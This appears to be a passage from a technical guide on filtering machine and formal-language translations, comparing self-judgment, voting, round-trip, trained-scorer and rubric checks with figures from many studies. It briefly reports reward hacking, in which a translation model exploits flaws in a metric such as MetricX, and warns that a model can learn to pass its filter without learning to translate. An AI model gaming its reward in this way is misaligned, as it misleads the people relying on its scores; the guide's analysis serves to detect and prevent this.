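Xu, Zhu and colleagues measured the exaggeration with three open models translating from Yoruba. Each model generated up to 32 translations of a sentence and chose the best according to its own feedback.

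| Candidates | Bias, DeepSeekMoE | Bias, Mixtral | Bias, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

A rising bias alone does not prove that quality fell, because choosing the highest-scoring candidate raises the bias anyway. But a bias of 20.9 means that the translations Llama 2 chose from 32 candidates deserved −20.9 or lower on average, close to the bottom of the scale. The models were weak and knew the source language poorly.

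With better models, choosing among candidate translations can do no harm and still improve quality very little. Bhardwaj and colleagues' outside judge gave the best of five Sanskrit translations an average score of 85.58, compared with 85.27 for a single attempt. That gain of 0.31 took about five times as many tokens. Two runs of the single-attempt system differed by 0.21, so the gain is barely larger than normal variation between runs.

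As with discarding translations, the score used to select them can't show whether quality improved. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) chooses translations with one automatic metric and evaluates them with different ones.

### Training on what passes

A model trained on filtered translations also learns from the errors that passed the filter. In the earlier example, 90 of the 900 translations that passed contained misconceptions. A misread idiom produces the same wrong translation every time, so it is easier to learn than slips, which tend to vary from one sentence to the next. If the new model then filters its own output, it will probably approve that wrong translation again.

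The judge's flaws matter more in reinforcement learning, because training repeatedly adjusts the translator to produce whatever scores well. *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on training translation models, describes the danger as reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Mending the Holes* (2026) documents reward hacking even with MetricX, a metric built and trained to score translations, because the metric failed in many different ways.

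Training a model on its own scores can still work. In *SSR-Zero*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) started with the base version of Qwen2.5 7B and about 13,000 sentences in English or Chinese, without translations. For each sentence, the model wrote 16 translations, rated each from 0 to 100 and learned from the ratings. The table gives averages from two automatic metrics on three test sets.

| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
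|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| Standard instruction-trained model | 85.2 | 81.8 |
| Base model trained on its own ratings | 87.4 | 86.4 |
| Base model trained on COMETKiwi's ratings | 87.9 | 86.8 |

The improvement of 11 to 13 points over the base model probably overstates how much better the model became at translating. Replies in the wrong language, with added commentary or with several translations scored zero under the rating prompt, so the model could gain a lot just by learning to return one clean translation. The instruction-trained model is a fairer comparison, and the self-trained model still beat it by 2.2 and 4.6 points, so its ratings must have contained useful information.

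This result is compatible with shared misconceptions, because a model that can recognise its slips can learn to make fewer of them even if its false beliefs stay the same. The experiment can't show whether those beliefs changed, because no person judged the translations and one of the two metrics was a larger version of COMETKiwi. Adding COMET's reference-based scores to the reward raised the averages further, to 88.0 and 87.2.

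Developers who train a model in several rounds should have people label a new random sample of its translations after each round, and keep a list of the idioms and terms it gets wrong. If the same errors recur while the pass rate rises, the model is learning to pass the filter without learning to translate those idioms and terms.

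## When the translation is into a formal language

When a model translates the sentence "For every natural number there is a larger prime" into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, it should write something like this:

```
theorem larger_prime : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by sorry
```

Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there exists" and ∧ means "and". The word "sorry" holds the place of the proof. Suppose the model writes ∃ where the first ∀ should be:

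```
theorem larger_prime : ∃ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by sorry
```

The original means that there are infinitely many primes. The second version means only that some number has a larger prime, and 0 and 2 are enough to prove it. Lean's compiler accepts both because both are well formed. It catches unknown names, missing brackets and mismatched types, but it doesn't compare the code with the English sentence, so only a judgement about whether their meanings match can catch the wrong quantifier.

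The same problem arises outside mathematics. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate traffic and wildlife laws into logic and check the result by translating it back. The next section covers this method.

### What the compiler misses

Many formal statements compile without being faithful to the original. In *Beyond Compilation*, an agent run by GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, and 198 of the translations compiled. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded each of those from 0 to 10 for faithfulness, and both gave 131 of them a score of at least 9. Three people reviewed the 67 that fell short, and a majority judged 54 of them unfaithful, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled were wrong.

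Showing a model the compiler's error messages helps, but it improves accuracy less than it improves the compile rate. Across different versions of the agent, it raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points and the share that the judges accepted by 27. The other 22 points were statements that compiled but the judges rejected. A model that keeps repairing its code until it compiles can end up with a valid statement that doesn't mean the same thing as the original.

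### Nearly binary, but hard to see

A formal statement with one wrong symbol is usually a different theorem, whereas a slightly inaccurate English translation may still be useful. Correctness in a formal language is therefore close to binary, which suits a yes-or-no question. The builder also has less need to decide how to treat minor errors, which were the hardest to detect in the Pali translations.

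Some cases are still debatable. In *Beyond Compilation*, pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of one set of translations. One dispute was over whether a statement must spell out a property that Lean's types already guarantee.

A claim can also have several faithful Lean translations, and a judge may reject an unfamiliar one. GPT-5.2 gave two almost identical translations grades of 10 and 2. In nine other cases where it graded two translations of the same statement differently, Lean proved them equivalent, so at least one grade in each pair was probably wrong.

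Errors are hard to see because the meaning of a formal statement depends on definitions that are not written in it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of 1 − 2 + 3, which equals 2. If the translation declares the numbers to be natural numbers, which cannot be negative, Isabelle evaluates 1 − 2 as 0 and the whole sum as 3.

*Beyond Compilation* has a subtler case. The source statement is that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's mathematical library defines the "inverse" of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix then meets both conditions but lacks the identity, so the Lean statement is false. Gemini gave the Lean statement 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

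Assumptions can also contradict each other, which makes any conclusion provable. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a theorem about the points where a certain function equals zero, listed in order of absolute value. The Lean version ordered them by real part instead, and no list can satisfy that condition together with the others. All the language-model judges and trained scorers in the comparison approved the Lean version.

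### How many wrong statements judges pass

*CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 500 pairs of a mathematical problem and a Lean statement, where half the statements are correct translations. The statements came from an existing collection, so the models below were not judging their own translations.

| Judge | Reasons before its verdict | Correct statements passed | Wrong statements passed |
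|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 95.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 96.0% | 24.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 97.2% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o | no | 95.6% | 60.0% |

All four models passed nearly every correct statement, but the two reasoning models caught far more of the wrong ones. Strictness alone doesn't explain this, because the sensitivity measure d′, which separates ability from readiness to say "yes", is 2.65 for Gemini and 1.45 for GPT-4o. Size doesn't explain it either, since Qwen3-8B, which reasons, was 79.8% accurate, while the much larger Qwen2.5-32B, which does not, was 73.0% accurate.

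The earlier advice to take an immediate verdict by default came from tests of general judging. For formal statements, it is probably better to start by having the model reason before it gives a verdict, although the reasoning models here were also mostly newer, which may explain some of their advantage.

The benchmark makes judges look somewhat better than they would in a filter that runs after the compiler, because 50 of its 250 wrong statements do not compile and would already have been removed. GPT-4o passed 150 of the 250 wrong statements, or 60%. If it caught all 50 that don't compile, it passed 75% of the other 200.

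Newer models do better. Mei and Douglas tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on three labelled collections: theorems about special functions, graduate-level problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems with human-written Lean statements.

| Collection | Wrong before filtering | GPT-5.5: wrong statements passed | GPT-5.5: wrong among those kept | Opus 4.6: wrong statements passed | Opus 4.6: wrong among those kept |
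|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 61% | 10% | 16% | 25% | 31% |
| Graduate-level | 30% | 9% | 4% | 23% | 9% |
| ProofNet | 56% | 13% | 15% | 22% | 21% |

Each judge missed a similar share of the wrong statements in all three collections. The error rate after filtering varied much more, mainly because the collections had different error rates to begin with. GPT-5.5 was stricter, so it also rejected more of the correct statements (8% to 18%, compared with 1% to 12% for Opus 4.6).

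Both models judged statements less accurately in batches. Given 16 at a time, GPT-5.5 passed 12% to 19% of the wrong statements and Opus 4.6 passed 27% to 40%. A filter should send each statement separately, even though this costs more.

Some apparent mistakes by judges are mistakes in the labels. Mei and Douglas found 18 translation errors among graduate-level statements that the data set had labelled correct. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts recheck two standard collections of human-written Lean statements, and found errors in 16.4% of one and 38.5% of the other. They used these collections to build a test of 859 items, on which the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time.

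### Whether more votes help

The 2026 blog post *Can LLMs tell if a Lean 4 statement is faithful* tested whether sampling a judge's verdict repeatedly makes the judge more reliable. Qwen3.6-27B received a mathematical statement and a Lean version, reasoned about them and ended with TRUE or FALSE. It did this 31 times for each pair, and the majority answer became the final verdict.

The larger of two data sets had 1,381 pairs sampled from ProofNetVerif, which contains labelled machine translations of undergraduate problems. The other had 158 pairs, mostly graduate-level. Two PhD students had scored these from 0 to 10, and an average of 8 or more counted as faithful. Both sets already existed, so again the judge was not the translator. The prompt also included information from a search of Lean's library.

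| Data set | Faithful before filtering | Faithful among those kept | Faithful statements kept | Unfaithful statements kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNetVerif | about 32% | 76.0% | 90.4% | 13.7% |
| Graduate-level | about 61% | 80.9% | 100% | 37.3% |

The shares before filtering can be calculated from the other three columns. After Qwen's filtering, the graduate-level set had a higher share of faithful statements than ProofNetVerif, but only because it started with a higher share. Filtering multiplied the odds that a statement was faithful by 6.6 on ProofNetVerif and by only 2.7 on the graduate-level set.

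Collecting more verdicts changed little, because all 31 agreed for 88.1% of the ProofNetVerif statements and 69.3% of the graduate-level ones. For the same reason, raising the cut-off from 16 TRUE verdicts to 25 or 30 can affect only the statements on which the verdicts differed, about 12% of ProofNetVerif. A builder could stop after three or five matching verdicts and use the saved computation for a stronger judge.

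The library search didn't clearly help either. It raised the share of faithful statements among those kept from 75.0% to 76.0% on ProofNetVerif, but lowered it from 82.4% to 80.9% on the graduate-level set. Showing the judge a correct Lean version raised the share to 84.1% on ProofNetVerif, but a filter for new translations has no such reference.

The post also tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write proofs. Only 47.4% of the ProofNetVerif statements it accepted were faithful, so a model that is good at proving theorems may still misjudge what they mean. About 4% of its replies contained no readable verdict. Under the test's rules, one such reply invalidated the whole vote, so 60% of its votes were thrown out. A filter should ignore unreadable replies and count the rest.

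### Judges trained for the task

Peng and colleagues also trained their own judges on 4,000 Lean statements with expert feedback, plus additional examples for some versions. Training raised the accuracy of the best judge, based on Qwen3-32B, from 85.6% to 87.0%, compared with 89.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any special training. The Qwen3-32B judge passed fewer wrong statements after training (14.4%, down from 24.8%), but also fewer correct ones (88.4%, down from 96.0%). Its d′ fell from 2.43 to 2.26, so training seems to have made it stricter without making it better at telling right from wrong. A higher cut-off might have had the same effect. Smaller models gained more, with one version of Qwen2.5-7B going from a d′ of 0.79 to 1.47.

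A trained judge can still greatly improve a weak translator's results. Peng and colleagues used one to check statements by a separate model, Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B, and people then checked the results for 50 problems. Kimina was right on 38% when it tried once, 54% when it retried until its code compiled, and 84% when it also had to satisfy the judge.

In a sample of 500 problems, the judge accepted a statement for 12.6% on the first try and for 52.8% within 200 tries. Retrying this many times also raises the chance that the judge accepts a statement with an error it can't detect.

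Peng and colleagues used this method to build a collection of 285,957 statements, with a second judge as a final filter. Human reviewers checked statements from 11 of its 12 sources and judged between 69% and 100% of them correct, depending on the source. The average weighted by source size is about 77%, so nearly a quarter of the collection may be wrong, although the reviewers applied a strict standard.

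Lu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *FormalAlign*, took a different approach and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to produce a score without asking it a question. The score is

alignment score = (certainty + similarity) / 2

Certainty is the length-adjusted probability that the model assigns to the Lean statement given the English one. Similarity measures how close the model's internal representations of the two statements are.

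One test problem asks how many "ligs" equal 80 "lugs", and the answer is 63. The correct Lean conclusion is 63 × a = 80 × c, where a and c are the values of a lig and a lug. The faulty version has 80 × c = 63 instead, but it still compiles. Its certainty is 0.25 and its similarity is 0.94, so its score is 0.59, below the cut-off of 0.7.

To test the score, Lu and colleagues mixed each correct statement with 21 wrong ones, made by, for example, changing a number, swapping = and ≠, or substituting a statement from another problem. FormalAlign picked the correct statement 99.21% of the time on basic theorems similar to its training data and 66.39% of the time on competition problems. Their summary lists GPT-4 at 88.91% and 64.34% on the same sets, but their main results table lists it at 90.23% and 67.24%, which would put it ahead on the competition problems. In that table, GPT-4 also beat FormalAlign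 on the other two sets tested.

FormalAlign's model had learned to translate into Lean, but it did not write the statements in this test. The task is also easier than filtering, which requires comparing statements about different problems. Here, most of the 22 candidates are nearly identical, so anything that makes the whole statement improbable, such as an unusual way of writing it, lowers all their scores together.

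Mei and Douglas used FormalAlign as a filter, with a cut-off of 0.3 on its certainty. Of the 20 ProofNet statements it accepted, 16 (80%) were wrong, compared with 56% before filtering. Filtering also increased the share of errors in the graduate-level collection, from 30% to 35%, and reduced it only for special functions, from 61% to 42%. A different cut-off might have worked better, but high scores on the selection test do not guarantee a useful filter.

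### When the translator is also the judge

*Beyond Compilation* comes close to testing a modern self-critique filter, because GPT-5.2 ran the agent and was also one of the two judges. The second judge, Gemini, had little influence because, across all the systems tested, it accepted almost 99% of the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted.

An expert checked 70 of the agent's statements that both judges had accepted, and confirmed 67 as faithful. If that rate holds for all 131 accepted statements, about 125 were faithful. The judges also rejected 13 faithful statements, so about 138 of all 198 statements, or 70%, were faithful. The filter raised the share of faithful statements from about 70% to 96% and kept about nine in ten of the faithful ones. It passed roughly 6 of 60 unfaithful statements, or 10%, but the audit was small, so the share could be anywhere from 4% to 22%.

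This result is much better than P(True)'s on French and German, but the judge was also far more capable and gave a grade instead of a yes/no score. The same two judges passed two of six unfaithful statements by Aristotle, a system from another company. That gives no sign that GPT-5.2 passed its own errors more readily, but six statements are too few to rule it out.

Chen, Wu and colleagues also had one model both translate and judge, but they used its criticism to revise statements instead of discarding them. Their model writes a Lean statement, then criticises and rewrites it until it finds no more faults, all in one reply. The table compares this model with one that had the same training data but wrote each statement only once. The percentages show how many final statements were both accepted by Lean's compiler and judged faithful by a different model, Qwen3-235B.

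| Problems | Written once | With self-criticism, before reinforcement learning | With self-criticism, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competitions (miniF2F) | 82.7% | 85.2% | 87.7% |
| Undergraduate (ProofNet) | 59.1% | 62.3% | 65.6% |
| Putnam competition | 40.8% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 30.0% | 46.7% |

Self-criticism helped most on AIME 2025, the hardest set, but that set has only 30 problems. Human reviewers confirmed 86.1% of the final model's miniF2F statements and 69.4% of its ProofNet statements, close to the automatic figures.

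The model learned to criticise its own work through reinforcement learning, in which one outside judge rewarded faithful final statements and another rewarded accurate criticism. Without the second reward, its result on Putnam problems fell from 57.3% to 52.1%, while its results on miniF2F and ProofNet stayed the same. A model without this training may be a less reliable critic of its own work, especially on difficult mathematics.

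## Which other checks to run beside it or instead

Other checks use different evidence about a translation than the yes/no score does. A check is worth running beside the filter if it catches errors that the filter passes, even if it is less accurate overall.

### Agreement among several translations

If a model translates a sentence ten times and the versions differ in meaning, the model is probably unsure of the sentence. An agreement check uses a small model to rate how close in meaning each extra version is to the translation the builder means to keep. It needs no token probabilities, so it works with any provider. But for a 30-token translation, ten extra versions add 300 output tokens, while an immediate yes/no verdict adds one.

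*Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk*, whose final version has the title *CoCoA*, combines agreement with the model's own probability:

uncertainty = u × average of (1 − s)

Here u is an uncertainty computed from the token probabilities, such as the negative logarithm of the sequence probability, and s is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the translation and one of the samples. Suppose two translations both have a u of 0.4. If the first has an average similarity of 0.9 to its samples and the second 0.5, their combined uncertainties are 0.04 and 0.20, so the filter discards the second before the first. Multiplying the two parts worked better than adding them.

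On translations from French and German into English by three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, CoCoA had a PRR between 0.62 and 0.75. These figures are for the most probable of several sampled translations. Length-adjusted sequence probability alone did nearly as well on these, so agreement improved the PRR modestly. When the models always chose the most probable token instead, the PRR fell to about 0.5. That is no reason to switch to sampling, because the translations were better without it, according to COMET, for all three models and both language pairs.

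Two measures that used only the agreement among all the samples had a PRR of 0.24 to 0.35, below sequence probability for every model. Comparing the samples only with the translation under test worked better, and adding the token probabilities usually improved the result further. Builders who can read a model's internal state can also train a small model to predict the disagreement from that state, without any human labels. The filter then takes less compute because it needs only one translation per sentence.

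The main weakness of agreement is that a model can make the same mistake every time. If all the samples share an error, the average of (1 − s) is 0, and so is the uncertainty, however improbable the translation was. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this effect in question answering. They drew 15 extra answers to each question and separated the wrong answers the model repeated every time from those that varied. The table shows AUROC averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

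| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in meaning | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Agreement was the best of these methods at detecting errors that varied, but it did worse than guessing on errors that repeated. P(True) also did worse on repeated errors than on varying ones, but it still detected some of them, so it is worth running the yes/no question beside an agreement check. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

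Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. Two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. The questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, so the size of the effect on translation is unknown.

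A check for agreement can also miss small differences. For example, a general similarity model may rate "He ate two apples" and "He ate ten apples" as very similar. Stricter comparisons are possible in formal languages, where a program can sometimes test whether two versions are equivalent. Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, included one such task, turning questions into database queries, and found that agreement was widely associated with correctness across their eight data sets.

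*Clustered Self-Assessment* combines agreement between sampled answers with the model's own judgement. It groups the answers by meaning, shows the model one option per group, and uses the probability the model assigns to each option as the confidence in that option. A translation filter built this way would need a "none of these" option, since all the groups could be wrong.

### Translating back

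A round-trip check translates the output back into the source language and compares the result with the original. Both texts are in the same language, so even a builder who can't read the target language can inspect the failures.

Annan, Aziz and Moore (2026), in *MargEmbed-Akan*, used back-translation to check English questions that they had translated into Twi, a language of Ghana, to train a search model. They first used mechanical tests to remove translations that were empty, identical to the source, implausibly long or short, or full of one repeated word. They then translated the rest back into English and compared each result with the original question, using a model that represents a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. A question passed if the two had a similarity of at least 0.80.

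The round-trip check removed 134 of 35,629 questions (0.4%), fewer than the 170 that had already failed the mechanical tests. The similarity cut-off of 0.80 was lenient, since the median was between 0.94 and 0.97 in each of the four sets of questions. Annan and colleagues report that the rejected translations were clearly broken and that subtler errors remain in the data.

A stricter cut-off would still miss wrong translations that translate back perfectly. The earlier example "Il a posé un lapin à Marie" means "He stood Marie up", but the literal mistranslation "He put down a rabbit to Marie" can translate back to the original French word for word. The correct translation might come back as "Il a fait faux bond à Marie", which means the same but shares fewer words with the source, so a check based on matching words would score the mistranslation higher. Text that the model left untranslated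 also comes back unchanged, so the test for copied text has to come first.

This weakness matters more when a builder uses the round trip to choose among candidates. Wangni (2024), in *Language Models and Cycle Consistency for Self-Reflective Machine Translation*, generated several translations of each of 100 short texts, translated them all back, and kept the one whose back-translation shared the most words and phrases with the original. The scores rose with larger models and with more candidates, which Wangni took as confirmation that the measure tracks quality. But the highest score tends to rise with the number of candidates anyway, and the experiment had no human ratings to show whether the translations were better.

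### A round trip for laws and logic

If the translations are in a formal language, a program can compare them exactly. Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The model translates a rule into a logical formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. Each step is a separate call with no memory of the others. A solver, which is a program that reasons about logical formulas, then searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes. The solver takes less than a second, so the two extra model calls take up nearly all of the check's time.

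Between 45% and 66% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the body of law. For each failure, a model diagnosed which of the three steps had gone wrong and repaired it, up to three times. This raised the pass rate to between 78% and 86%. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's failures and GPT-5.2 did the repairs, the pass rate reached 91% for traffic and 95% for wildlife. Model calls per repaired rule also fell, from 14.6 to 7.9 for traffic and from 26.4 to 6.1 for wildlife.

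A round trip can fail even when the first formula is correct. When Claude diagnosed its own failures, it traced 25% to the first step for traffic rules and 32% for wildlife, and the rest to later steps. A filter that discards every failure could therefore lose many good formulas. These shares are rough, since diagnoses can depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-5.2 traced 85% of traffic failures to the first step when the prompt told it to examine the steps in order, but 9% when it considered all three together.

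A round-trip check can also miss errors. Suppose a rule forbids passing a stopped school bus while its lights are flashing, and the first formula leaves out the lights. The English made from that formula will leave them out too, and so will the second formula. The solver then correctly finds the two formulas equivalent, but it misses the error because it never compares either formula with the original rule.

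To look for such cases, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare the original English with the returned English. Across all their repair methods, it labelled the two texts unrelated or contradictory for 16% of the rules that passed and 28% of those that failed. Passing is therefore some evidence that a translation is faithful, but weaker evidence than a formal proof of equivalence might suggest. The small model makes mistakes on legal text, and there were no human verdicts to correct its labels. A filter could ask its yes/no question about these two English texts, which would give it another chance to catch the missing condition.

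### Trained scorers and invented content

Trained quality-estimation models such as COMETKiwi are much smaller than most language models, so they take little compute to run on a large data set. They also don't rely on the translating model's interpretation of the source. They are less reliable for languages and kinds of error that were rare in their training data, which is why COMETKiwi ranked the Pali translations almost randomly.

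Translation systems occasionally hallucinate, producing fluent text that has little or nothing to do with the source. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) compared ways to detect this in 3,415 German-to-English translations by a small dedicated system. Earlier researchers had picked these translations as suspicious, and professional annotators had found hallucinations in 323 of them.

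| Method | AUROC, all invented content | AUROC, fully unrelated to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning across languages (LaBSE) | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Whether each text implies the other (XNLI) | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Source's share of influence on the output (ALTI) | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Sequence probability, adjusted for length | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Trained quality estimation (COMET-QE) | 0.70 | 0.66 |

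COMET-QE, the trained scorer, did worst, although it was among the best tools at the time for judging general translation quality. Dale and colleagues explain that such models were trained on few very bad translations, so COMET-QE gave similar scores to translations with invented content and to those with milder errors. It was much better at choosing among alternatives. When Dale and colleagues generated new candidates for the problem sentences and picked the best with COMET-QE, LaBSE or ALTI, the share of translations with invented content fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

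LaBSE has the opposite weakness, since it missed most errors that were not inventions. No method reliably separated partly invented translations from correct ones. Even with LaBSE, when the cut-off was strict enough to catch 90% of the inventions, only 26% of the flagged translations were inventions. Some of the others had different errors, so discarding them wasn't always a loss.

*Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) cites several studies in which cross-lingual similarity detected invented content better than metrics such as COMET. But language models fail in different ways from the older system that Dale and colleagues tested. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) reviews research on 100 translation directions in which language models' inventions were mostly text in the wrong language, extra text after the translation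 and failed attempts to translate. Language identification and a length limit can catch many of these with very little computation.

Dale and colleagues suggested checking individual tokens instead of whole sentences when only part of a translation is invented. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) does this for Sinhala to English, with a model that labels each token of the translation as supported or invented. Its synthetic errors include swapped names, changed numbers and exchanged roles (who did what to whom). A whole-sentence similarity score can miss fluent mistakes like these.

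### A separate model with a rubric

Another language model can judge the translation against written criteria. This takes one call per translation and gives the builder reasons for a rejection. It is most likely to help where the translator repeatedly makes an error that the judge does not make. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B got wrong every time. They also trained small classifiers to detect Qwen2.5 7B's repeated errors from models' internal states. Adding Llama 3.1 70B's internal state to Qwen's raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.88.

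*Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* uses a rubric called FAITH, in which a judge model rates each translation from 1 to 5 on fluency, accuracy, idiomaticity, terminology and handling of format. Llama 3.1 405B translated training examples into Hindi, and a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family judged them. Keeping only the examples that received full marks and passed a second check that the reply still suited its prompt reduced the set from 200,000 to about 100,000.

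Filtering did not clearly improve the model trained on the filtered translations. It solved 43.4% of the Hindi maths problems and followed 55.5% of the instructions, compared with 44.3% and 57.1% without filtering. Its conversation score rose from 4.5 to 5.0 out of 10, but that test had only 40 prompts. Halving the data reduced the computation needed for training, but the results don't show that the discarded half was harmful.

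NVIDIA's *FAITH Evaluation Inside Translation* documents a looser version in the company's current software. This version averages the five ratings and by default keeps translations that average at least 2.5. NVIDIA recommends that level only for removing noisy data and gives 3.5 as an example of a stricter setting. Averaging can hide a serious fault, because a translation rated 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else averages 4.2 and passes either cut-off. A builder who cares about faithfulness should set a separate minimum for accuracy.

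Two details of the software can also distort the results. A rating of 0 means a criterion does not apply, for example when a text has no specialist terms, so a rule that requires full marks has to ignore zeros or it will reject good translations. The filter also keeps translations whose ratings it could not read, so that someone can inspect them. These should go into a separate file, or they will enter the data unchecked.

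### Putting the checks in order

The mechanical tests come first because they take almost no compute and leave fewer translations for the checks that need more. For human languages, they should look for empty or copied text, the wrong language, an implausible length, repeated phrases, added commentary and missing numbers. For formal languages, the compiler serves as the mechanical test.

Any check added to the yes/no score should make different mistakes from it. To find such checks, the builder runs several candidates on a labelled sample and lists the unfaithful translations that each one passes. Suppose the sample has 100 unfaithful translations and the yes/no score passes 40 of them. A reworded question to the same model also passes 40, including 36 of the same ones. A round-trip check passes 50, but only 20 of them are among the yes/no score's 40. If a translation must pass both checks,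 adding the reworded question leaves 36 errors and adding the round trip leaves 20, so the round trip is the better addition even though it passes more errors on its own.

Requiring translations to pass both checks also discards more of the faithful ones, as does requiring a pass on several separate questions. It is often better to discard only translations that fail both checks and have a person review those that fail only one, if there are few enough.

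People should also review a random sample of the translations that every check approved. This can uncover errors that all the checks miss and give an estimate of how common they are. Translations on which the checks disagree are a good place to find errors, but they don't include the ones every check misses, and their error rate is a poor guide to the rest of the data.

### Testing whether the yes/no score still helps

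A yes/no score can work well on its own and still add nothing to the other checks. A quick test is to group labelled translations that the other checks rate about equally, then compute the score's AUROC within each group. If the AUROC is close to 0.5 in every group, the score only repeats information the other checks already provide.

A score with an AUROC above 0.5 may still change few decisions. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, across eight models and five sets of questions. The weighted vote gave the same answer as a plain majority vote 98.5% of the time, and no weighting method was reliably better than the plain vote. A combination of six signals, fitted on one set of maths problems, gained nothing on the other four sets. One signal reversed in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where a higher answer probability indicated a correct answer with reasoning off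 and a wrong one with reasoning on.

The deciding test therefore compares two complete filters, one with the yes/no score and one without it. Both must keep the same number of translations. Otherwise, the stricter one may look better only because it keeps fewer. The comparison needs fresh translations, but only those on which the filters disagree need labels, because the rest can't affect the difference between them.

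Suppose each filter keeps 7,500 of 10,000 translations, and each keeps 500 that the other discards. The builder labels 100 from each group of 500, without showing the labellers which group they came from. If 60% of those kept only by the old filter are unfaithful, and 25% of those kept only by the new one, then

reduction in unfaithful translations = 500 × (0.60 − 0.25) = 175

with a 95% range of about 110 to 240. If the old filter had let through 750 unfaithful translations, the error rate among those kept would fall from 10% to about 7.7%. Had the two shares been about equal, the builder could drop the yes/no question.

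The same test works for any other check. Since an immediate yes/no verdict takes so little compute, the builder should also try keeping it and removing the check that takes the most, such as the ten extra translations.
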